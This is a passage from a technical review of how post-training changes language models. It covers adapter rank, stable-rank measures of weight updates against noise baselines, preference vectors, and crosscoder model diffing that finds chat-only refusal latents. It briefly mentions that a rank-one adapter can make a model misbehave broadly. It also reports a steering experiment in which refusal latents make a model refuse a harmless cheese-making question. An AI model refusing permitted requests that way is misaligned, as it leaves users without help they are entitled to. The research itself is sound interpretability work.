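where A has r rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and α/r is a fixed scale. A first reduces the d input numbers to r numbers. B then writes each of these r numbers into the output along its own direction. B usually starts at zero, so at first the adapter has no effect.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Training adjusts the adapter's 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, 0.78% as many as the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. For a rank-one adapter, the figure would be 0.05%.

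*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, is the most careful comparison of performance at different ranks. It varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-one adapter learned as well as full fine-tuning. (A rank-one adapter can also be enough to make a model misbehave in a wide range of situations.) In SFT on Tülu 3's instruction data and on a set of reasoning examples, high-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning, while low-rank adapters kept up for a while and then fell behind.

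Thinking Machines attribute the difference to how much information the model has to learn. In this kind of reinforcement learning, each attempt gets a single reward, which carries about one bit if it only marks the answer right or wrong. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore supply at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-one adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters to store them. SFT text carries roughly one bit per token, so a large dataset can contain more information than a small adapter can store.

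By the same calculation, preference tuning should need little capacity, since Tülu 3's roughly 354,000 preference labels carry at most 354,000 bits. But the company did not test preference tuning, and DPO also learns from the wording of responses that the model may not have written, so it may absorb information beyond the labels.

A low rank did not mean the change could be limited to a few places. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLPs, even when each had about 0.25 billion parameters. The company advises putting adapters in every layer.

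### Thirteen trained numbers

Even a rank-one adapter has millions of parameters, because each matrix needs its own A and B. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed this floor with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix and their strengths. The main experiments use two such directions per matrix. Each P is a fixed random matrix that mixes these directions, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which several weight matrices can share.

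Reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on six tests from 40.3 to 50.1 by training only 13 parameters, and to 53.2 by training 196. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2. The paper's headline result is that training 13 parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. That result is less certain because the main table lists the model's accuracy before this training as 88.2%.

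SFT gained much less than reinforcement learning from training so few parameters. On GSM8K, SFT reached 83% with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%.

The update's 13 trained parameters are spread across all 28 layers of the model. Each layer has seven adapted matrices, for a total of 196, so each parameter controls about 15 matrices. The update has very few trained parameters and a rank of at most two in any matrix, but it is dense across weights and layers, at least before rounding.

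Morris and colleagues suspect that the necessary knowledge was already in the model and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. They started from instruction-tuned models and tested them only on math. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. So the number 13 depends on the model and the task.

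### One update, several ranks

Adapters show that a small update can be enough, but full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the rank, and the update it produces isn't low-rank in the strict sense. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices in four released models had an average rank of 99.8% of the maximum after DPO, 99.2% after KTO, 99.5% after PRIME and 99.4% after GRPO.

Those figures sound decisive, but a little noise is enough to give any matrix full rank. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, published in October 2026, Muhammad Usman Altaf compares several softer measures, all of which start from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the update:

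- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest.
- The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy, the sum of the squared singular values.
- The entropy effective rank is exp(−Σqᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. It equals the number of directions if all are equally strong, and falls as they become unequal.
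- Stable rank, as before, is the total energy divided by that of the strongest direction.

Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1. Its threshold count is 1,000, its entropy effective rank is about 986, and its 90% energy rank is 891. Its stable rank is (100 + 999)/100, or about 11, because the strongest direction has 100 times the energy of any other. All four numbers are correct, and the other 999 directions together still hold 91% of the energy.

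None of these numbers means much without its value for a matrix with no structure at all. For stable rank, theory supplies one. If the entries of a matrix with m rows and n columns are independent random numbers with variance one, their squares add up to about mn, and the largest singular value is about √m + √n. The stable rank is therefore close to

mn/(√m + √n)²

The stable rank of a random square matrix is about a quarter of the maximum possible, or about 1,024 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

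Altaf fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on instructions and measured the update with each method. For the noise baseline, the same measures went on the difference between two random initialisations of the network. These are the averages over all attention and MLP matrices, as a share of the maximum rank:

| Measure | SFT update | Noise | Update is below noise by |
|---|---|---|---|
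| Threshold count | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% |

So the same update uses 97% of the available directions by one measure, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The difference from noise is larger in some matrices, such as the 896-by-896 query matrices, where the stable rank is about 29 for the update and about 226 for noise.

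The weight update has a few strong directions, but most of its energy is spread across many weak ones. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, seven times the share in a random matrix, but it takes more than half of all the directions to reach 90%.

The strongest directions may still account for much of the update's effect. In Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf kept roughly the strongest eighth of the update's directions, which held 41% of its energy, and deleted the rest. Accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell only from 63.4% to 59.3%, and the share of answers in the requested format fell from 96.5% to 90.6%. However, the base model already scores 59.5% on the full GSM8K test with a prompt that suits it, so accuracy is not a sensitive measure of what post-training added.

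An update can also have a short description without being sparse or low-rank. BitDelta, a compression method that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, keeps only the sign of each entry in the update and one scale for each matrix. The compressed update has one bit per weight and no zeros, and according to Altaf the method loses little.

### Instructions, Wikipedia and scrambled text

A concentrated update would be a sign of alignment only if other kinds of training did not also produce one. Altaf tested this by training two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: 10,000 instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with their words in random order. Each run used the same optimiser settings and about the same number of tokens, and kept the weights in 32-bit numbers so that rounding could not erase small changes.

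| Training text | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Wikipedia, words shuffled | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Noise, for comparison | 43.6% | 35.4% |

Instruction tuning does not stand out in either model. In Qwen, the first three updates are nearly the same. In SmolLM2, they differ by far more than a change of random seed would explain, but the instruction-tuning update falls between the Wikipedia and code updates.

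Training on scrambled text gave the most concentrated update in both models. In SmolLM2, a single direction held 21% of the update's energy on average. This result remains unexplained. Scrambled text teaches a model little beyond which words are common, so the update may mainly push the model towards common words, but Altaf found that some of the strongest directions in the instruction and code updates did this too. Whatever the explanation, we can't take a concentrated update as a sign that the model has learned something well organised.

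The training text had more influence on which directions the update used. Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of two updates and computed their overlap. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0.02 to 0.04 if the directions are random. Two SmolLM2 runs on the same kind of text overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51, and runs on different kinds of ordinary text by only 0.12 to 0.13. In Qwen the gap was smaller, with 0.26 to 0.32 for the same kind of text and 0.20 to 0.22 for different kinds. Even very different texts changed the weights along partly shared directions, which presumably depend more on the pretrained model or the optimiser than on the task.

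### Preference tuning with scrambled labels

Altaf ran a similar control for preference tuning. One run trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of responses. The control run used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the model trained on the real labels favoured the better response 65% of the time (74% with a second seed). The control did so 51% of the time, which is about chance.

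The real DPO update and the control update were almost indistinguishable by these measures. They were the same size, and their stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum. The real DPO run overlapped with the control by 0.27 and with a second real run by 0.28. The same low stable rank appears when the model learns no preference, so it is not enough to show that preference tuning adjusted only a few mechanisms.

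This result supports only limited conclusions. The experiment used one small model, which learned its preferences only weakly. DPO's loss is log 2, or 0.693, before training starts, and the average loss over the real run was 0.69. A run that learned much more might leave a clearer trace. The control also kept half of the real labels, so the two runs shared those labels as well as their text.

The measures also ignore sign. An update and its opposite have the same stable rank and the same strongest directions, even though one might make a model more helpful and the other less. If swapping a pair's labels mainly reverses its effect on the weights, a run with mixed labels could move the weights back and forth along the same directions as a run with the original labels.

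### Preference vectors

Comparing whole updates, including their signs, gives a different result. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of each SFT model with DPO, one on the real labels and one with every label reversed. They subtracted the reversed model's weights from the ordinary model's to get what they call a preference vector. They made one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness in each of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

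The cosine between the two updates ranged from −0.47 to −0.71. It would be 1 if the labels made no difference, and it might be −1 if only the labels mattered, since reversing them could then reverse the update. Each update is the sum of a part that stays the same when the labels are reversed and a part that changes sign. If the two updates are equally long, the part that changes sign holds (1 − cosine)/2 of the squared length, which here is between 73% and 86%. So the labels determined most of the update in these models.

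This doesn't strictly contradict the swapped-label control, since stable rank and subspace overlap can't detect the part that changes sign. Liang and colleagues also used larger models and several times as much preference data. A cosine between the real update and the half-swapped one would help show how much of the difference comes from the measures and how much from the training.

The preference vectors were also similar across three random seeds, with cosines of 0.98 to 0.999 between them. Liang and colleagues describe the vectors as lying along a single dominant direction, which could suggest a rank-one change to the weights. They analysed a matrix whose three columns were the vectors from the three seeds. If three vectors of equal length have pairwise cosines of 0.999, one direction must hold nearly all the energy of such a matrix, so the analysis confirms that the runs agree. Each vector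 has billions of entries, and the update it describes could still have full rank in every weight matrix.

The agreement was much weaker for PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model. On Llama 3.1 8B, PPO updates for the same goal had cosines of 0.87 to 0.93 across seeds. But when the team subtracted the update for the opposite goal, the resulting preference vectors had cosines of only 0.21 and 0.26. Most of the change that PPO repeated across seeds must have been common to both goals, because the subtraction removed it. The team attributes the remaining variation to noise in the rewards.

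When the team added preference vectors to the SFT model with multipliers between −1 and 1, helpfulness and harmlessness rose and fell smoothly with the multiplier. A single number can therefore set the strength of a preference, although finding its direction took two full DPO runs. The helpfulness and harmlessness vectors had cosines of 0.34 to 0.40 with each other, so the two preferences are not entirely separate.

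### Released models

Small training runs may not resemble the post-training of widely used models, so Altaf also measured thirteen released pairs with up to 8 billion parameters and found the same pattern. The threshold count was between 91% and 99% of the maximum in every pair, while stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. For Qwen3-8B, stable rank was 8.2% of the maximum, compared with 37.3% for noise.

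The OLMo 2 family, a predecessor of Olmo 3, allows the stages to be measured separately. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the SFT update was 9.8% of the size of the weights, the DPO update was 0.4%, and the reinforcement-learning update was 0.3%. The DPO and reinforcement-learning updates had the lowest stable ranks in the whole set, at 1.2% and 1.3% of the maximum. These low ranks are not reliable evidence that preference tuning is especially concentrated, because the updates are so small that rounding to bf16 dominates them. Only 13% of the DPO update's directions and 3% of the reinforcement-learning update's were stronger than anything rounding could produce. Altaf draws no conclusion about preference tuning from these updates.

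SFT therefore accounts for almost all of the distance between the base model and the final one. But distance is a poor guide to the effect on behaviour. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, DPO nearly tripled the chat score from SFT.

While checking these files, Altaf found that the main version of the released base model was not the parent of the SFT model. The cosine between their weights was 0.00, and the true parent was a checkpoint stored on a separate branch. Yet the difference between the two unrelated networks had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of random matrices, nearly the same ratio as for the genuine SFT update. Random matrices are therefore a weak baseline, since a stable rank below theirs doesn't even show that one network was fine-tuned from the other.

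### An unchanged rank and a broken model

In *Timber* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues measured the rank of the whole weight matrix before and after post-training, rather than the rank of the update. They found that post-training left the entropy effective rank of the weights in Llama and Qwen3 models almost unchanged, at about 85% of the maximum, and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial.

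Altaf reproduced the measurement on two of their Qwen3 pairs, where the effective rank changed by 0.13% and 0.06%, and then asked how much it would change if the update were random. The test added random numbers to every attention and MLP matrix of the Qwen3-0.6B base model, scaled so that each matrix moved as far as it had in real post-training:

| Model | Change in effective rank | GSM8K accuracy |
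|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 59.5% |
| Base model plus random update | 0.5% | 4.1% and 4.8% in two draws |
| Base model plus random directions with the real update's singular values | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Instruct model (the real update) | 0.13% | 64.5% |

The random update barely changed the effective rank but ruined the model's performance. Many of its answers hit the length limit, and even among those that finished, only 7% to 8% were correct, compared with 63% for the base model.

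Effective rank does not detect the damage because it depends only on how strong the directions are, not on where they point. The update is small relative to the weights, so the strong directions keep nearly the same strength.

This is one test on one small model, but a single counterexample is enough to show that an unchanged rank doesn't imply a superficial change. It doesn't show that post-training is deep. If anything, the real updates have some structure that preserves the effective rank, since they changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random updates did across seven pairs of models.

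*Timber* also proposes an edit that keeps the update's strongest directions and shrinks the rest, using the update's effective rank as the cutoff. Because that rank is high, the edit affects only about 1% of the update's energy. Altaf found no measurable gain from the edit on GSM8K. Wu, Yang and colleagues had reported a five-point gain for this model on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, but Altaf found a change of at most one point, with an uncertainty of about three. Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised GSM8K accuracy from 62.3% to 65.8%, but seemed to lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

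Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR, DPO and SimPO leave the singular values of the weights almost unchanged and barely rotate the strongest directions, while SFT disturbs both. A similar caution applies here, because SFT updates are often much larger, as in OLMo 2, and a larger update would usually disturb more whatever its direction. One comparison used SFT and RLVR models with similar mathematics scores, but their updates could still differ in size. Random updates of the same size would be a fairer baseline.

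Zhu and colleagues think that rank-one adapters work in reinforcement learning because useful updates avoid the weight matrix's strongest directions and need to change little. As evidence, they found that PiSSA, an adapter that starts from those directions, gave no clear benefit and often made training collapse at high learning rates. But TinyLoRA, which can only recombine each matrix's strongest directions, performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning. So reinforcement learning may usually avoid the strongest directions, but it can evidently succeed using only those directions.

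## Which internal features differ between a base model and its chat version?

A weight update shows how far training moved a model, but not which concepts the training affected. In model diffing, researchers run the base and chat models on the same text and compare their activations, looking for directions that one model uses and the other doesn't. If post-training is sparse in the sense that it adds only a few concepts, such as one for harmful requests, the comparison should return a short list of these directions.

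When each model has its own SAE, a latent with no match in the other SAE doesn't necessarily show that the models differ, because two dictionaries can divide the same activations in different ways. To avoid this problem, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder, which uses one dictionary for both models, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They presented it as preliminary work, but several later comparisons build on it.

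### How a crosscoder works

Both models read the same text, and at each token the researcher records the activation of the same layer in each model. The crosscoder's encoder takes the two activations, h_base and h_chat, and computes one number for every latent:

f = ReLU(e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + b)

Here e_base and e_chat are learned vectors, b is a learned constant, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Most latents have f = 0, so only a few are active for each pair of activations. The decoder rebuilds the base model's activation by summing f × d_base over all the latents, and the chat model's by summing f × d_chat. Each latent therefore has one value of f, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model.

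Training minimises the errors in both reconstructions plus a penalty, which in the original version is

μ × the sum over all latents of f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction and μ sets the weight of the penalty. This is an L1 penalty, like the one in the SAE formula.

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, d_base is useless, and the penalty should shrink it to nothing. The relative lengths of the two directions can therefore serve as a label:

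Δ = ½(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

A latent with two equally long directions has a Δ of 0.5, and one with no base direction has a Δ of 1. By the usual convention, a latent is base-only if Δ is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. A chat-only latent's base direction is therefore less than a fifth as long as its chat direction. Standard crosscoders don't enforce these categories during training, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out, so researchers assign latents to them afterwards.

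### Why shared concepts can look new

Earlier work suggested that chat-only latents were concepts that fine-tuning introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26, using 100 million tokens each of web text and conversations. Of these latents, 3,176 (4.3%) appeared to be chat-only. But relatively few of them had a clear meaning, and the team identified two ways in which the L1 penalty could make a latent look chat-only when it was not.

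They call the first one "complete shrinkage." Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Suppose also that each model's loss is simplified to half the squared error plus 0.3 times the length of the latent's direction. The length that minimizes this loss is the true strength minus 0.3, which is 0.7 for the chat direction and zero for the base direction, so Δ is 1. The latent is therefore labeled chat-only, even though the base model represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength.

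The other is latent decoupling. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 and an activation of 1 incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The crosscoder could instead use two latents that are active at the same time, one with only a base direction and the other with only a chat direction. The penalty is again 2, and the reconstructions are identical. So the loss gives no reason to use the shared latent, and a concept that both models have may appear in the dictionary as one base-only and one chat-only latent. (An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would not have this problem. Its penalty for the shared latent would be √2, or about 1.4, which is less than 2.)

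To find the false labels, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and its activations on many tokens, and finds the multiplier β that best fits them to the base model's activations. It then does the same for the chat model. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat should be near zero if the latent is specific to the chat model, and near one if the concept is equally present in both.

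For a latent that is either on or off, β equals the strength of the concept multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. So a ν of 0.3 could mean that the base model has the concept in the same places at 30% strength, or at full strength in 30% of those places. To separate the two artefacts, the team also applied the test to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activation and to the reconstruction error. The concept should appear in the error if the crosscoder shrank the base direction away, and in the reconstruction if it split the concept in two, because other latents then supply it.

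Both problems turned out to be common. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 had a ν above 0.6, which the team counted as false.

### Counting latents instead of penalising length

To fix this, the team replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. Across a batch of tokens, it keeps the activations that are largest after scaling by the lengths of the latents' directions, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Because BatchTopK doesn't penalise length, it doesn't push a weak base direction towards zero. It also discourages splitting, because a shared latent counts once towards the limit and a split pair counts twice.

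The number of chat-only latents in Gemma fell from 3,176 to 134, and only one of those was false. The same thing happened in every pair of models the team compared:

| Models compared | Chat-only, L1 | False | Chat-only, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
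| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

Later comparisons have adopted BatchTopK too, including *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which applied it to models from different developers.

The last two rows of the table compare models that had both already been through post-training, so unsurprisingly, further training added fewer chat-only latents. The zero for reinforcement learning is still informative because that model was trained for unusually long, and in the weight counts by Zhu and colleagues, models trained this long had the fewest unchanged weights. Many weights can evidently change without producing a single chat-only latent.

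BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared latents. It selects the latents that reduce the total error most, and a shared latent reduces error in both models. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and so displaces a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model and does nothing for the other. A real but modest change in the chat model could therefore be missed. The team tried selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones showed decoupling. The count of 134 may well be too low, and nobody has a version that removes both biases.

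Some evidence suggests that crosscoders also favour chat-only latents that are active often. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings. Minder and colleagues likewise found that their chat-only latents were often active more frequently than shared ones. If a latent has to be active often to be listed as chat-only, the list is most likely to miss rare behaviours.

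### What the chat-only latents respond to

Unlike the latents from the first crosscoder, the 134 from BatchTopK mostly have a clear meaning. Several concern refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another is active on stereotypes, such as a user saying they dislike French people, but not on a question about building a bomb. A third is active after the model has refused. Others respond to false statements by the user, requests for a summary, jokes, and the length of answer the user wants.

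Some of the distinctions are subtle. One latent responds to questions about the model's own experiences and feelings. Its activation is 57 when the user asks when the model was scared, compared with 16 when the user asks when people are scared. Another seems to track the limits of the model's knowledge. It is strongly active when the user asks for the current price of gold and inactive when the user asks what determines the price.

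To check that the refusal latents affect behaviour, the team added their directions to the chat model's activations while it read a harmless question about how to make cheese. With the harmful-instructions latent, the model began by saying it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety precautions. With the stereotypes latent, added at five times the strength, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. Both times it then talked about how cheese is made, so each latent was enough to start a particular kind of refusal but not to sustain it.

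About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. This has two possible explanations, and both could apply to the same latent. The base model has probably seen very few of these markers, so its activations on them would differ from the chat model's regardless of what else training changed. The markers also come just before the reply, which makes them a natural place for the model to combine information about the request, and Minder and colleagues cite evidence that refusal relies on information gathered there.

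The training text seems to affect the count. Minder and colleagues examined a smaller L1 crosscoder that another group had trained on the same two models, using text without Gemma's chat template. It had 265 chat-only latents out of 16,384, or 1.6%, compared with 4.3% in their own crosscoder. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could both be responsible.

### How much of the difference these latents carry

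A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have little effect on the model's output. To measure this effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contribution of chosen latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence to compare this hybrid's next-token predictions with the chat model's. If the chosen latents captured every difference that affects the predictions, the divergence would be zero.

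Using all the latents in the dictionary closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens, where the gap was more than three times as large. The team left out the first token to make a later comparison fair. The two crosscoders did almost equally well, so the L1 version had captured the same information but labelled it badly.

These percentages are for the full dictionary, which includes every shared latent whose two directions differ as well as the 134 chat-only latents. The gap they are based on is only the part of the difference between the models that is already present in layer 13, because the upper layers of the hybrid come from the chat model even when no latents are added.

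Another experiment suggests that the difference is somewhat concentrated in a small set of latents. The team took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them into halves. In the early tokens, the half with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. So about 1,600 latents, or 2% of the dictionary, accounted for well over half of what the full dictionary could achieve at the start of a response. That is a fairly sparse change, but it involves more than ten times as many latents as are labeled chat-only.

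Token position also mattered. A hybrid that used the chat model's full activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else did as well as the hybrid with those 1,600 latents, or slightly better.

But the dictionary misses a lot. In one version of the experiment, the team gave the hybrid only the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this worked slightly better than giving it the reconstructed part, but in the early tokens it worked less than half as well. Any count of latents leaves out this remainder, which could consist of a few concepts that the dictionary has no room for or of many small changes.

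### New concepts or old ones in new places

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that post-training recombines a model's existing concepts and adds few or none, although the discovery of latents for harmful requests seems to imply that it added a new one. The team found that SAEs trained on base models reconstruct the chat models' activations about as well as the base models' own, but that the latents are active on different inputs. In a case study of refusal, they identified latents in the base model's SAE that became active on harmful instructions in the chat model, and interventions on those latents confirmed that they control refusal.

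The two results may describe the same change, which can appear as a new latent in a crosscoder and as an existing latent active on new inputs in a base-model SAE. Suppose the base model uses a direction for danger when reading stories about accidents, and the chat model uses the same direction for those stories and also for harmful requests. A base-model SAE has one latent for this direction, which becomes active on harmful requests in the chat model. A crosscoder can't describe the change that way, because each of its latents has a single activation for both models. It needs one latent for stories, with the same direction in both models, and another for harmful requests, whose direction is zero in the base model. Latent scaling will confirm that the second latent is specific to the chat model, because the base model doesn't use the direction on harmful requests.

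Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that activates differently. They found signs of the latter in the L1 crosscoder, where 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so the two models apparently represented those concepts in the same way but used them on different text.

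In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model. This is evidence against the simplest kind of reuse, in which a chat-only latent takes over one existing direction unchanged. A chat-only latent could still combine several existing directions, which is closer to what Galichin and colleagues describe.

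A base-model SAE has the opposite bias, because it has no latents for concepts that the base model lacked. If post-training added a new direction, the SAE would either fail to reconstruct it or approximate it with a mixture of old latents, which would look like reuse. Good reconstruction limits how much the SAE can miss overall, but a few rare new directions would hardly affect the average error.

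*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) describes a method that falls between the two. The researchers start with an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the SAE as well and track how its latents change. Since each latent has a known starting point, they can see whether its direction moved. For now, reuse is the better-supported account of refusal, because it is backed by interventions on latents known to have existed before training. Whether reuse also holds for concepts such as the limits of the model's knowledge is an open question.

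### Similar activations, different codes

A much larger change appears if one compares the latents' activations directly. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model separately on four tasks: logical inference, grade-school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Chopra measured the cosine between activations before and after training, then passed both through a fixed SAE with 262,144 latents and measured the cosine between the resulting codes. These are the results for layer 22 of 26 at the end of training:

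| Task | Cosine between activations | Cosine between SAE codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so this experiment shows how narrow SFT changes a chat model, not how a base model becomes one. Chopra concludes that the activations appear stable but their meaning changes substantially. However, the size of the drop depends partly on how the SAE works.

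The SAE sets a latent to zero if its value is below that latent's activation threshold and otherwise leaves the value unchanged, so a small change in value can switch a latent on or off. Suppose four latents each have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning changes their values before the threshold is applied from (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) to (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9). The cosine between these two lists is 0.99. After the threshold is applied, the lists become (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0) and (1.1, 0, 1.1, 0), and their cosine is only 0.5 because the third latent has replaced the second.

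How much this matters depends on how many latents are near their thresholds. Strongly active latents influence the cosine most, and a small change is unlikely to switch them off. Chopra found the same pattern with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents, so near-duplicates replacing each other in a very large dictionary are not the only cause. But the experiment has no baseline for noise. A simple one would be to add a random vector of the same length as the real change to each original activation and measure how far the cosine between the codes falls.

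The activation cosine probably understates the change. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either vector. Activations can also contain a large component that is the same for every token and carries no information about the text. If this component supplied 90% of each activation's squared length, two activations that shared only this component would still have a cosine of 0.9. In that case, a cosine of 0.96 would mean that the informative parts have a cosine of only 0.6, close to the figure for the SAE codes. Chopra didn't measure the common component, so the true size of the change lies somewhere between the two columns of the table.

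The activation changes from a single training run were concentrated in one direction early in the network and spread over many directions later. In layer 7, one direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation in how activations changed, depending on the task. In layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17% to 33%.

Chopra also reports that refusal training, unlike the other three tasks, disrupted more latents in layer 7 (30) than in layer 22 (10). These counts follow from the procedure, which looks for directions of change that switch unusually many latents on or off and lists the ten most affected latents for each. Refusal training had three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. That difference is only weak evidence that models learn safety in their early layers.

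### Six methods of preference tuning

If preference tuning made the same small change whatever the method, different algorithms should have similar effects on a model's internals. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six algorithms on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. All six used versions of the same preference dataset, including GRPO, which did not use checkable answers in this study.

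Part of the study used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict from a model's activations which of two responses people preferred. The table gives the accuracy in each model's best layer:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| PPO | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
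| SimPO | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read from the activations, PPO and SimPO made almost no difference, and DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read in two of the three models. Sinha and colleagues then trained crosscoders on each pair of models. Most latents were shared in every pair, but DPO tended to rotate their directions and ORPO tended to weaken them. Sinha and colleagues conclude that alignment methods change models in qualitatively different ways, and that the effects also depend on the model.

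All three models had already been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so it doesn't compare base and chat models. The researchers also trained only rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices, which means they chose to make the changes low-rank and not to modify the MLPs directly.

The differences between methods are hard to interpret too. Learning rates ranged from 0.0000005 for DPO, SimPO and KTO to 0.000005 for ORPO, and the paper doesn't report how far each run moved the model. PPO and SimPO may have preserved the original features only because they changed the models very little. ORPO seriously damaged Llama, whose score on a test of conversation fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, and that damage may explain its weakened latents. Each method's probes also used that method's own version of the dataset. The fairest comparison is between DPO and SimPO, which used the same data and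 learning rate, and their results did differ in Llama and Qwen.

The feature-level results have more basic problems. According to the paper, each SAE has 4,096 latents, but the latents it tracks through training are numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154. Either the dictionaries were larger than stated or the numbers refer to something else. Training on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048, as the paper describes, would take about 98 steps, so the learning rate would not have finished its 100-step warmup.

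In the crosscoders, 94% to 97% of the latents were dead (never active), so the reported shares describe only the remaining 3% to 6% of each dictionary. The crosscoders also cover different layers depending on the method. In Llama, for example, they cover layers 10 to 12 for PPO and 23 to 25 for KTO.

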